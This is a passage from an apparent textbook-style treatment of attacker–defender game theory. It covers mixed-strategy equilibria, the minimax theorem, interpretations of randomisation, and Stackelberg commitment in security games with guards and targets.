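The same method solves the costly-defence game. In this game, an attack costs 5 and takes 10 from an undefended target or 2 from a defended one, and defending costs 3.

If the defender defends with probability p, the attacker's payoff from attacking is −3 with probability p and 5 otherwise, an average of 5 − 8p. The payoff from staying away is 0, so the attacker is indifferent when p = 5/8. If the attacker attacks with probability q, the defender's average loss is 3 + 2q from defending and 10q from not defending, so the defender is indifferent when q = 3/8.

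Sagduyu and colleagues give the general formulas. The attack rate is the cost of defending divided by the amount defence saves, here 3/8. The defence rate is the attacker's net gain from an undefended target divided by the same saving, here 5/8. The attacker's average payoff is 0, since it must be indifferent between attacking and staying away. The defender loses 3.75 on average.

### Each side's odds come from the other side's payoffs

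Each player's rate has to make the opponent indifferent between their options, so it depends on the opponent's payoffs. The attack rate therefore does not depend on the cost of attacking, and the defence rate does not depend on the cost of defending.

| Version of the costly-defence game | Attack rate | Defence rate | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3/8 | 5/8 | 3.75 |
| Attack costs 4 instead of 5 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3.75 |
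| Defence costs 2 instead of 3 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 2.5 |
| Defended targets yield 0 instead of 2 | 3/10 | 1/2 | 3 |

If attacking becomes cheaper, the defender defends more often, without making attacks more frequent. Cheaper defence reduces the number of attacks but does not lead the defender to defend more often. A more effective defence is used less often, because a smaller chance of meeting it is enough to deter the attacker.

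The attack rate stays at 3/8 only while the cost of attacking is between 2 and 10. As the cost falls from 10 to 2, the defence rate rises from 0 to 1. When the cost is below 2, the defender is already defending all the time, and the attacker always attacks.

The two-site game follows the same rule. Holt and Palfrey proved that raising both of the attacker's payoffs at site 1 by the same amount leaves the equilibrium attack rate unchanged. In one of their examples, the payoffs rise from 2 and 8 to 6 and 12. The attacker still chooses site 1 one time in three, but the defender guards it 8/9 of the time instead of 4/9. Scaling both payoffs up lowers the attack rate. Doubling the original payoffs to 4 and 16, for example, reduces it from 1/3 to 1/5. Guarding site 1 then lowers the attacker's payoff there by 12 instead of 6, so fewer attacks are enough to keep the defender indifferent.

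Holt and Palfrey call these predictions unintuitive, and they designed their experiment to test whether people behave this way. They also note that Robert Powell, a political scientist, reached similar conclusions from a model in which the defender can split its resources between two sites.

The rule compares equilibria, so it applies only after both sides have adjusted. If the attack cost falls to 4 and the defender doesn't notice, attacking yields 1 on average against the old defence rate of 5/8. A well-informed attacker would then attack every time until the defender responded.

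### The minimax theorem

In the two-site game, the attacker's guarantee and the defender's cap were both 16/3. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that the two are equal in every zero-sum game in which each side has finitely many pure strategies.

Suppose the defender has m choices and the attacker has n, and let A(i, j) be the attacker's payoff when the defender makes choice i and the attacker makes choice j. If the defender's mixture is p and the attacker's is q, the expected payoff E(p, q) is the sum of p(i) × A(i, j) × q(j) over all pairs. Von Neumann's *minimax theorem* states that for every such table of numbers,

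min over p of (max over q of E(p, q)) = max over q of (min over p of E(p, q)).

By the minimax theorem, the lowest cap the defender can put on its average loss equals the highest average loss the attacker can guarantee. This shared amount is called the value of the game, and some pair of mixed strategies achieves it.

According to *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem*, the French mathematician Émile Borel had posed the problem, and he communicated von Neumann's first announcement of the result to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. Von Neumann gave a completely different proof in 1944, in his game theory book with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, argues that in 1928 von Neumann did not yet think of the theorem as a result about linear inequalities, which is how the proof sketched here treats it.

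The attacker's guarantee can never exceed the defender's cap, for the same reason as with pure strategies. The harder half of the theorem is showing that the attacker's best guarantee equals the defender's lowest cap.

Each defence corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the payoffs of the different attacks against it. In the two-site game, guarding site 1 is the point (2, 7) and guarding site 2 is the point (8, 4). The defender's mixtures are the points on the line segment between them. For any number t, the points with both coordinates at most t form a region that extends left and down without limit from a corner at (t, t).

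If the segment touches the shaded region, the defender has a mixture that holds every attack to t or less. If it doesn't, some straight line separates the two, because such a line always exists between a closed, bounded convex set and a closed convex set that do not meet. (A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points.) The line has an equation of the form w₁x + w₂y = c, with the defender's segment on the higher side. Neither weight can be negative, because the shaded region extends without limit to the left and downwards and would then cross the line. We can scale the weights to add up to 1, so the attacker can use them as the probabilities in a mixture. The weighted average is t at the corner (t, t) and more than t everywhere on the defender's segment, so this mixture gives the attacker more than t on average against every defence.

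So for any t, either the defender can hold the attacker's expected payoff to at most t, or the attacker can guarantee more than t. Let v be the lowest cap the defender can achieve. For every t below v, the defender cannot hold the payoff to t, so the attacker can guarantee more than t. The attacker can therefore guarantee v, so the most the attacker can guarantee equals the lowest cap the defender can achieve.

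In the two-site game, the shaded region first touches the segment, which lies on the line x + 2y = 16, when t reaches 16/3. The weights 1 and 2, scaled to add up to 1, give the attacker's equilibrium odds of 1/3 and 2/3. With more attacks, the picture needs more dimensions and a plane replaces the line, but the argument is the same. Theorem of the Day gives a shorter argument using linear programming, which is also how analysts usually compute the odds.

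### Nash's extension

Von Neumann's theorem covers two players with exactly opposed payoffs. Nash proved in 1951 that "every finite game has an equilibrium point". His result holds for any finite number of players and any payoffs. The equilibrium may be in mixed strategies, and a pure equilibrium counts as a mixed one in which each player puts all the probability on one choice.

In Nash's proof, all players adjust their mixed strategies simultaneously by a fixed rule. If a pure strategy has a higher payoff than a player's current mixture, the player increases its weight by the difference. The player then rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

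Suppose both sides in the two-site game start by choosing each site with probability 0.5, which gives an average payoff of 5.25. Attacking site 2 has an expected payoff of 5.5, which is 0.25 above the average, so its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Dividing by the total weight of 1.25 gives a new probability of 0.6. Guarding site 1 has an expected loss of 4.5, which is 0.75 better than the average, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 1.25/1.75, or about 0.71.

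The rule changes the odds continuously and always produces a valid set of mixtures. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, implies that the rule leaves at least one set of mixtures unchanged. Nash showed that this set is an equilibrium. Among the pure strategies a player uses, at least one has an expected payoff no higher than the player's average, so it gets no extra weight. If any other strategy did get extra weight, the first one's share would shrink. Since the shares don't change, no strategy gets extra weight, so no player could gain by switching. The proof does not show that players who repeatedly adjusted in this way would ever reach an equilibrium.

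The economist John Harsanyi remarked at a 1994 Nobel seminar that two-person zero-sum games have very few real applications outside the military field (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*). This was one reason he valued Nash's result, which covers conflicts where one side's gains do not equal the other's losses.

In a zero-sum game, as Nash noted, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of "good strategies" that von Neumann's theory recommends, so a player using an equilibrium mixture is guaranteed to do no worse on average than the equilibrium payoff, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee may not hold in other games. In the costly-defence game, a defender playing the equilibrium odds of 5/8 loses 3.75 on average if the attacker also plays its equilibrium mixture, but 6.875 if the attacker always attacks. A defender who always defended would never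 lose more than 5.

### Where the theorem stops

Both theorems require a finite number of choices. With infinitely many, the gap between what the two sides can guarantee can remain even when both mix. In an example Abraham Wald gave in 1945, two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. Whatever mixture one player adopts, the other can name a number large enough to win almost certainly, so neither player can guarantee more than a negligible chance of winning.

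In 1957, Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe found a failure that looks much more like a military problem than naming the largest number does. It is a version of the *Colonel Blotto* game, in which two commanders divide their forces between battlefields and the larger force wins each one. The attacker and the defender each have one unit of force to divide between two sites, in any proportions. The defender also has half a unit permanently stationed at site 2. The attacker's payoff is 1 if it wins a site, 0 if it ties at one site and loses the other, and −1 if it loses both.

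The attacker can guarantee an average payoff of 1/3, for example by sending everything to site 1 with probability 2/3 and everything to site 2 with probability 1/3. The defender can hold the average to 3/7 by placing 1/4, 1/2 or all of its mobile force at site 1, with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Because neither side can do better and 1/3 is less than 3/7, the game has no value, and no pair of mixed strategies is even approximately stable.

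The problem arises when both sides put just under half a unit at site 1. Each wants to be closer to 1/2 than the other while staying below it, but there is no largest number below 1/2. Payoffs jump where the forces match, so getting a little closer can change the result completely. The minimax theorem does hold when payoffs vary continuously and the choices fill a closed, bounded range, as Jean Ville showed in 1938.

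In practice forces come in whole guards or whole vehicles, which makes the game finite and restores a value, though it may not be obvious which one. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* works through cases where both sides must choose from the same evenly spaced amounts. If 1/2 is one of the available amounts, the value is 2/5, however fine the spacing. If it isn't, the value is 3/7. In that second case, if the modeller wants to keep one of the ties, its position has to move slightly to fit the grid. The value then becomes 1/3, 2/5 or 1/2, depending on whom the change favours, and 1/2 is outside the range between the original guarantees.

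Another solution is to allow a broader kind of mixed strategy. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) proves that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if probabilities only need to add up over finitely many separate events. Ordinary probability theory also requires this for infinite sequences of separate events. Under the weaker requirement, a player can put probability 1/5 on "just under 1/2" without putting it on any particular number.

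This restores an equilibrium to the Sion–Wolfe game, but its value depends on how close each side can get to 1/2. The attacker's payoff is 2/5 if both sides can get equally close and 1/3 if the defender can get closer. Khan and colleagues conclude that a model with a continuous range of choices is incomplete until the modeller specifies which large finite game it represents. For an analyst of a real conflict, the size of the smallest unit and the treatment of ties can therefore matter as much as the budgets.

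### What the guarantee covers

The strongest argument for mixing in a zero-sum game is that the defender does not need to predict the attacker. A defender who guards site 2 with probability 5/9 loses 16/3 on average whichever site the attacker chooses, and could publish the odds without increasing that expected loss.

The defender must keep the outcome of the draw secret. An attacker who learns where the guard will be tonight gains 7 if the guard is at site 1 and 8 if the guard is at site 2, which averages 7.56 under the equilibrium odds. The defender would do better to guard site 1 openly every night and lose 7.

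If the attacker learns the draw with some probability and otherwise knows only the odds, 5/9 remains the defender's best choice as long as that probability is below 3/4. Above 3/4, the defender should give up on secrecy and always guard site 1. The defender therefore doesn't need to keep the roster perfectly secret, but does need to keep it reasonably secret for randomising to help.

The guarantee also applies only to the average loss. On any given night, the defender still loses 8 if the draw sends the guard to site 2 and the attacker chooses site 1. When both sides use their equilibrium odds, this happens with probability 5/27.

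### What the guarantee costs

A defender who sticks to the equilibrium odds gains nothing when the attacker departs from equilibrium. If the attacker chooses site 1 three times out of four instead of the equilibrium one time in three, this defender still loses 16/3 on average. A defender who always guarded site 1 would lose only 3.25 on average.

But a defender who does this becomes predictable too. If the attacker's habit was a trap, or if the attacker changes its mind, each attack on site 2 will cause a loss of 7. A defender can also make a smaller adjustment. Guarding site 2 with probability 1/3 instead of 5/9 lowers the average loss against this attacker by about 0.83, to 4.5, but raises the worst-case average loss by about 0.67, from 5.33 to 6. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how sure the defender is about the habit.

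Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium odds, a player still does worse by using a choice that is not in the equilibrium mixture. In the version with the remote shed, an attacker who goes to the shed gets 1 instead of 16/3, even though the defender never guards it.

### Why keep to the odds?

The indifference condition seems to undermine itself. If guarding site 1 and guarding site 2 lose the same against the attacker's equilibrium mixture, the defender has no reason to use 5/9 rather than some other probability. It could guard site 1 every night and lose no more. Osborne (2004) shows in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* that in every two-player game with two choices each, if a true mixture is a best response, every other mixture is an equally good one.

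In a zero-sum game, the guarantee gives the defender a good reason to randomize. The defender is indifferent between pure strategies only while the attacker keeps to the probability 1/3. Guarding site 1 every night is therefore as good only if the attacker doesn't notice and adjust, whereas guarding it with probability 5/9 secures the guarantee whatever the attacker does.

Even a small risk of discovery gives the defender a reason to use its equilibrium probabilities. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the attacker has learned the defender's probabilities, though not the draw. If the attacker hasn't learned them, it uses its equilibrium mixture and the defender's choice of probabilities makes no difference. If it has, any probability other than 5/9 lowers the defender's expected payoff, so 5/9 is strictly best. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* develops a similar idea for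 two-person games in general. Each player privately estimates the chance that the opponent will find out its mixture. Nearly every player then has a strictly best strategy, and the resulting behaviour is close to the original equilibrium.

The guarantee does not justify the equilibrium odds in the costly-defence game, because always defending gives the defender a better worst-case payoff. Justifying the 5/8 in that game requires a different interpretation of a mixed strategy.

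Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, proposed that nobody needs to randomise. Each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons the opponent can't see, and the player does what is best given those payoffs. The player's choices therefore look random to the opponent. Game theorists call this *purification*.

Suppose that guarding site 2 lowers the defender's payoff by a small extra amount x that only the defender knows, and attacking site 1 raises the attacker's payoff by a small extra amount y that only the attacker knows. Each side knows only that the other's amount is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. In equilibrium, the defender guards site 2 whenever x is below about 0.04, and the attacker attacks site 1 whenever y is above about 0.17. Each side has a single best choice except exactly at its cut-off.

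| Range of the private amounts | Chance that site 2 has the guard | Chance of an attack on site 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.537 | 0.329 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.552 | 0.332 |
| None (original game) | 0.556 | 0.333 |

As the private differences in players' payoffs shrink, the odds of each choice approach the equilibrium mixture. Harsanyi proved this for equilibria of almost all finite games, provided that the players' differences are independent. The result explains how the equilibrium odds could appear even if no player has a reason to randomize. It is less useful as advice, because a security chief who follows a small private preference becomes predictable once the attacker works out that preference.

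Osborne and Rubinstein criticise a related reading, in which players act on private signals that have no effect on their payoffs. They doubt that people base deliberate decisions on things they consider irrelevant. They also consider such an equilibrium fragile. For example, if a manager's decisions depended on breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could upset it. Finally, they argue that anyone who explains a real mixture this way should identify the hidden factors, which economists rarely do. Harsanyi's version avoids the objection about irrelevant signals because his private differences do affect payoffs, if only slightly. The demand to identify the hidden factors still applies to it.

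Another interpretation, associated with Robert Aumann, treats a player's mixed strategy as the other player's beliefs about what that player will do. The defender picks one site, for whatever reason, and 5/9 is the probability the attacker assigns to the guard being at site 2. The equilibrium is a pair of beliefs under which every choice a player thinks the opponent might make is a best response to the opponent's own beliefs. Under this interpretation, there is no need to explain why an indifferent player would choose particular odds, because neither player chooses odds.

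Osborne and Rubinstein object that such an equilibrium predicts very little. It requires only that each player choose a best response to the equilibrium beliefs. In the two-site game, both sites are best responses for both players, so all four outcomes are consistent with the theory.

The equilibrium probabilities can also describe proportions of a large group. If many similar buildings face many burglars, 5/9 of the buildings could always guard site 2 and 4/9 always guard site 1. Osborne shows that, for anyone meeting a randomly drawn opponent, this is equivalent to each opponent randomising. Nash had already described a similar "mass action" reading in his doctoral thesis, alongside one that treats an equilibrium as a rational prediction. Harold Kuhn, who chaired the 1994 seminar, noted that neither appears in Nash's other publications. The population reading suits burglary better than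 a contest between one government and one rebel group. It also needs an explanation of what keeps the proportions at 5/9, since no individual building would lose by switching sites.

Ariel Rubinstein doubts that mixed strategies should be read as deliberate choices. He and Osborne accept that people sometimes randomise on purpose, as when poker players bluff or governments audit taxpayers. But a tax authority randomises to influence taxpayers, so it wants them to know the audit rate and is not indifferent to what that rate is. A model in which both sides choose simultaneously leaves out this motive. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that children playing a matching game with their fingers are mostly guessing what the other child will do or trying to mislead them.

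Rubinstein's *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991) describes game theory as a study of the concepts people use when reasoning about conflict, not as an attempt to predict behaviour. On this view, an equilibrium strategy includes both the plan and the considerations that make it optimal. The 5/9 would then help explain why neither site is the obvious one to guard, and it would be no surprise if real guards followed some other pattern.

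These doubts count more against the equilibrium as a description of behaviour than against the defender's equilibrium strategy as advice in a zero-sum game. A defender can choose the probability 5/9 for the guarantee it provides without believing that the attacker will choose 1/3, or is reasoning at all.

### A single encounter

Another objection is that expected payoffs are averages, and a defender may face only one attack. Someone who plays a thousand times can reasonably judge a strategy by its average payoff, but a government facing one possible catastrophe has no later rounds in which to offset a loss.

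When an attack can only succeed or fail, the numbers in the matrix are probabilities of success. If the attacker can predict the defender's strategy, always guarding site 1 gives a 70% chance of disaster and the mixture gives a 53% chance. The mixture is therefore better for any defender who prefers a lower chance of disaster, whether there is one attack or a thousand.

With more than two outcomes, maximising the expected payoff makes sense even in a game played only once, provided the payoffs reflect the player's attitude to risk. They do in the standard theory, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Osborne gives the example of a person with payoffs of 10, 9 and 0 for the best, middle and worst outcomes. This person would take the middle outcome for certain over any gamble between the other two that offers less than a 90% chance of the best. Someone who is terrified of the worst outcome has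 payoffs that reflect that fear, so the gamble with the highest expected payoff is the one they prefer.

Suppose the defender fears the loss of 8 so much that it counts as 12, while the attacker's payoffs stay the same. The game is then no longer zero-sum. The defender's equilibrium odds do not change, because they depend on the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker's chance of attacking site 1 falls from 1/3 to 3/13. Osborne and Rubinstein warn of a similar problem in the definition of a zero-sum game. Two players can rank three outcomes in opposite orders and still both prefer the middle one to an even gamble between the extremes. With mixed strategies, a game is zero-sum only if the players also have opposite preferences over gambles.

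There is also evidence that some people's preferences cannot be represented by such numbers at all. Osborne describes two choices between lotteries. In the first, people choose between $2 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $10 million, an 89% chance of $2 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of $2 million and a 10% chance of $10 million. Many people choose the certain $2 million in the first and the 10% chance of $10 million in the second.

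No set of payoffs produces both answers. The second choice differs from the first only in that an 89% chance of $2 million becomes an 89% chance of nothing in both options, so anyone who maximises an expected payoff must choose the same way in both. The people who gave these answers were thinking about hypothetical money, since no experimenter could afford to pay them the real amounts. In experiments with real but modest stakes, few choices conflict with the theory. Osborne points out that these experiments don't show what people would do when the stakes are very large.

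## When the sides value targets differently or the attacker can watch

In the two-site game, guarding site 2 with probability 5/9 is both the defender's minimax strategy, which minimizes the attacker's best expected payoff, and its maximin strategy, which maximizes the defender's own worst-case expected payoff. The two strategies coincide because the game is zero-sum.

If the defender counts the loss of 8 as 12, the minimax and Nash probability of guarding site 2 stays at 5/9, but it no longer minimizes the defender's own worst average loss. A defender using 5/9 loses 7.56 on average if the attacker goes to site 1. Guarding site 2 with probability 5/13 would minimize the worst average loss, at 5.85 whichever site the attacker chose.

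### Three targets and one guard

Korzhyk and colleagues separate the two aims with a game in which the attacker values three targets equally but the defender, who has one guard, does not. Catching the attacker at target 3 is worth three times as much to the defender as at target 1.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's payoff, no guard there** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attacker's payoff, guard there** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
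| **Defender's payoff, no guard there** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defender's payoff, guard there** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The defender minimizes the attacker's payoff by guarding each target with probability 1/3. The attacker then succeeds with probability 2/3 whichever target it attacks. Any other coverage leaves some target guarded with probability below 1/3, where the attacker could succeed more often.

The defender needs a different calculation to protect its own payoff. If it covers the targets with probabilities c₁, c₂ and c₃, its average payoff is c₁, 2c₂ or 3c₃, depending on which target the attacker chooses. The smallest of these is as large as possible when all three are equal, which gives coverage of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 and an average payoff of 6/11, or about 0.55, against any attack.

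| Coverage | Defender's average payoff, at worst | Attacker's average payoff, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (minimax) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 (maximin) | 6/11 | 9/11 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the defender uses the minimax coverage, which guards all three targets equally. If the coverage were unequal, the attacker would never attack the best-guarded target, and the defender would want to move the guard away from it. With equal coverage, the attacker is willing to attack any target. For the defender to be willing to guard all three, the attacker must choose them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, the same numbers as in the defender's maximin coverage. The defender then averages 6/11 wherever the guard is.

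### The Aumann–Maschler puzzle

The defender averages 6/11 in the Nash equilibrium, and maximin coverage guarantees the same amount whatever the attacker does. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler drew attention to games like this in 1972. It is hard to see why a player should use the Nash mixture when a safe strategy guarantees as much. In the three-target game, the Nash mixture of equal coverage earns only 1/3 if the attacker always goes to target 1, while maximin coverage still earns 6/11.

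The two payoffs must match. Suppose the defender uses its safe coverage while the attacker uses its Nash mixture. The defender gets exactly its guarantee, because the safe coverage earns the same against every attack. It also gets exactly its equilibrium payoff, because the Nash mixture makes every defence equally good. The same argument applies to any game where a player's safe strategy earns the same against every attack and the opponent's Nash mixture makes all the player's choices equally good. For the defender who counts 8 as 12, the guarantee and the equilibrium payoff are both an average loss of 5.85.

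Harsanyi called such games unprofitable and recommended the maximin strategy in them. The obvious reply is that safe play is unstable. An attacker who expects coverage of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 will go to target 3, and a defender who expects that should put the guard at target 3 every time and earn 3. But a defender who ignores this opportunity still gets 6/11, which is all the Nash equilibrium offered. The instability is a good reason not to predict safe play from both sides. It is a much weaker reason for a defender to avoid it, at least when the attacker can't see the coverage. (Experimenters have since tested unprofitable games in the laboratory.)

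The safe strategy can leave the defender worse off than equilibrium play, though. In another of Korzhyk and colleagues' games, the defender loses 0 from an attack on target 1 if the target is guarded and 1 if not. For target 2, the losses are 2 and 3. The safe strategy is to guard target 2, which limits the loss to 2. But the attacker gets 2 or 3 from target 1 and only 0 or 1 from target 2, so it will always attack target 1. The safe defender therefore loses 1, while a defender who considered the attacker's payoffs would guard target 1 and lose nothing. The puzzle arises only where the equilibrium gives the defender no more than the safe strategy guarantees.

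### Committing to the odds

The analysis so far assumes that neither side sees the other's strategy. But an attacker may watch a building for a month and work out how often the guard is at each door. In the *commitment model*, also called the Stackelberg model after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, the defender first fixes a mixed strategy, and the attacker observes its probabilities and then picks a best response.

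Korzhyk and colleagues use a 2×2 game to show the effect commitment can have. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two choose simultaneously, the leader plays a, because a gives the leader 1 more than b in either column. The follower's best response is c, and the leader gets 1.

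Now suppose the leader first commits to playing a with probability p. The follower gets p on average from c and 1−p from d, so it chooses d when p is below 1/2 and c when p is above 1/2. The leader can predict this choice, and gets 2 + p if the follower chooses d but only p if it chooses c.

| Probability of a | Follower's choice | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | d | 2 |
| 0.25 | d | 2.25 |
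| 0.49 | d | 2.49 |
| 0.5 | tie, d assumed | 2.5 |
| 0.51 | c | 0.51 |
| 1 | c | 1 |

The leader's best commitment is to play a and b half the time each, which earns 2.5. Playing the dominated choice b helps because it changes what the follower does. The commitment has to bind, because once the follower has settled on d, the leader would rather play a every time and collect 3. A follower who suspected this would go back to c.

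The leader gets 2.5 only if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, as the standard definition (a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*) assumes. Korzhyk and colleagues regard this assumption as mostly harmless, since the leader can usually shift the odds slightly to make the follower strictly prefer the choice the leader wants. If the follower broke ties the other way, this game would have no best commitment. The leader could get as close to 2.5 as it liked but never reach it, and at exactly half and half it would get 0.5. Lin and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen when a defender places sensors in a network.

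Under the standard rule that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, committing to a mixed strategy never leaves the leader worse off than in a Nash equilibrium. The leader can always commit to its equilibrium strategy, and the follower's response will then be at least as good for the leader as the follower's equilibrium strategy was. In a zero-sum game, commitment doesn't make the leader better off either, because of the minimax theorem.

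In the three-target game, commitment nearly doubles the defender's payoff. Suppose the defender covers the targets with probabilities 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, and the attacker knows this. The attacker chooses target 3, which is slightly less likely to be guarded, and the defender averages 0.96. This average approaches 1 as the coverage gets closer to equal. If the defender showed the attacker its safe coverage instead, the attacker would also choose target 3, but the guard would be there only 2/11 of the time and the defender would average 6/11. Nearly equal coverage is better when the attacker watches, so the Aumann–Maschler puzzle no longer arises.

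The attacker also needs less information when the defender commits first. In a simultaneous game, the attacker has to know the defender's payoffs to work out where the guard is likely to be. An attacker who has watched the building needs only its own payoffs and the odds of the guard being at each target. The defender still has to know the attacker's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest that this difference in what the attacker must know may help explain why the security systems in use rely on the commitment model.

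### Seeing the odds and seeing the draw

The attacker in this model sees the defender's probabilities but not where the guard is today. Lin and colleagues compared three cases with the same players and payoffs. In the first, the two sides choose simultaneously. In the second, the attacker sees the defender's actual placement, and in the third, the attacker sees only the probabilities.

In the game with two routes and one perfect sensor, a defender whose placement the attacker can see gets −1, because the attacker takes the other route. If the defender puts the sensor on each route half the time and hides the result, the attacker uses both routes. The sensor catches one intrusion and misses the other, so the defender gets 0. This payoff is the same whether the two sides move simultaneously or the attacker knows the odds beforehand. Revealing the odds therefore doesn't hurt the defender in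 this game, but revealing the placement lowers its payoff by 1.

Randomising can help the defender only if the draw stays hidden. If the attacker sees each draw before acting, each placement earns what it would have earned as a fixed choice. The defender's result is then an average of those amounts, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

Lin and colleagues also worked out who gains when the attacker can watch. If the attacker takes at most one route, simultaneous play already gives it the lowest payoff the defender could hold it to, so watching can't leave it worse off. The defender can't do worse by committing to odds. Watching can therefore benefit both sides, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. If the payoffs are exactly opposed after rescaling, simultaneous play and observed odds give each side the same payoff, and a visible fixed placement is never better than either for the defender.

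Real surveillance is noisy. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a debate that began in 1995, when Kyle Bagwell questioned whether a leader gains from committing to a pure strategy that the follower sees imperfectly. Later work found that a leader who commits to a mixed strategy keeps its advantage.

A defender can sometimes do better still by revealing something about the draw. *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Xu, Freeman and colleagues) extends earlier work in which the leader commits to a rule for sending signals as well as to the odds. Suppose there is one site, with a guard inside one day in three. An intruder gains 1 if the guard is away and loses 1 if the guard is there, so it gains 1/3 on average by going in and does so every day. The defender then parks a marked car outside whenever the guard is there, and also on half of the days when the guard is away. On days with a car,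 the chance of a guard is one half, so the intruder's average gain from going in is zero. If it stays away on those days, it enters only on the one day in three without a car, and successful break-ins fall from two days in three to one in three with no extra guards.

### When the defender need not know who is watching

A defender often doesn't know whether the attacker has done any surveillance. This matters in the 2×2 game, where the leader should play a every time if the follower can't observe the leader's strategy, and only half the time if the follower can. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a large class of security games the defender can use the same strategy in both cases.

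In the basic security game, one attacker picks one target. Each side's payoff depends on which target is attacked and whether it is covered, and covering the attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The two sides' interests may still overlap, since both may be better off if the attacker moves from a sensitive, heavily guarded target to an unguarded one that the defender cares little about.

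The first theorem is that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly its minimax strategies. To find one, the defender can ignore its own payoffs and choose a strategy that minimizes the attacker's best payoff, as if the game were zero-sum.

The proof replaces the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's and then adjusts the attacker's mixture to compensate. The defender's choice of which targets to cover depends only on the chance of an attack at each target multiplied by the amount that coverage saves there, so tripling the savings at a target has the same effect as tripling its chance of attack. For any equilibrium of the original game, we can therefore reweight the attacker's probabilities so that the defender's choice stays the same in the zero-sum version. In the three-target game, the attack probabilities are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 and the savings are 1, 2 and 3. The products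 are all equal, so the attacker in the zero-sum version chooses each target with probability 1/3.

The same reweighting explains why the equilibria of these games are interchangeable. The attacker's payoff is the same in all of them, but the defender's may differ. In a two-target example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender always guards target 1 and the attacker is indifferent between the targets. The defender gets 1 in the equilibrium where the attacker always goes to target 1, and 2/3 in the one where it goes there only two times in three.

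If every guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller part of it, then every strategy that is optimal to commit to when the attacker can watch is also a Nash strategy. This condition always holds when each guard covers one target at a time. If the guards are also identical and can go anywhere, there is normally only one minimax strategy, which is also the only Nash strategy and the only optimal commitment.

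The defender's strategy then doesn't depend on the chance that the attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues modelled a defender who knows only that the attacker observes the defender's odds with some probability. The defender can't do better with other odds if the attacker observes them, and the same odds are a best response to the attacker's equilibrium mixture if it doesn't. The strategy is therefore part of an equilibrium whatever the probability is.

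These theorems do not settle the Aumann–Maschler puzzle for an attacker who can't watch. Equal coverage is the Nash strategy in the three-target game, but it guarantees less than the safe coverage. The defender gains protection against misjudging the attacker's surveillance, provided the attacker otherwise behaves as the theory assumes.

### A formula for the coverage

When every target is worth attacking, the coverage has a closed form, which Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025) derive for any number of assets in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*. They require every asset to give the attacker the same average payoff, then solve for the coverage. Their example is a team that protects tanks against drones.

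Let g be the attacker's payoff from an uncovered asset, h its payoff from a covered one, and k the average payoff that all assets must share. An asset with coverage c pays the attacker g − c(g − h), so its coverage must be

c = (g − k)/(g − h).

With one guard the coverages add up to 1, and this fixes k:

k = (sum of g/(g − h) − 1) / (sum of 1/(g − h)).

In the two-site game, the first sum is 8/6 + 7/3 = 11/3 and the second is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. This gives k = 16/3 and a coverage of 4/9 for site 1, as before.

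The formula fails if it gives a coverage below 0 or above 1, so Iqbal and colleagues need conditions on the rewards and costs. The third target in the bombing example, which was worth too little to attack, would violate those conditions. They also average coverage over the defender's resources, so the coverages in their payoffs add up to 1 even if the defender adds a second guard.

The attacker is indifferent between the assets at this coverage, but the defender's payoff depends on which one the attacker picks. Iqbal and colleagues find three payoff regimes for the defender. In their example with eight assets, there is a single pattern of attacks for which no other pattern is at least as good for both sides.

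### Guards who must cover targets together

Some guards can't cover just part of a group of targets. An air marshal who flies out on one flight and back on another covers both or neither. In principle the marshal could travel one leg as an ordinary passenger, but Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the marshal would have to commit not to intervene in a hijacking on that leg, and the attacker would have to believe that commitment.

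They give an example with four targets in which this makes the result fail. One guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Targets 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's payoff, covered / uncovered** | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| **Defender's payoff, covered / uncovered** | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 | 1 / 0 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1, perhaps because it is a decoy. The attacker will never choose target 3 or 4, where its payoff is at most 1. If the attacker can't watch, the defender has no reason to guard those targets and always covers the first pair. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2.

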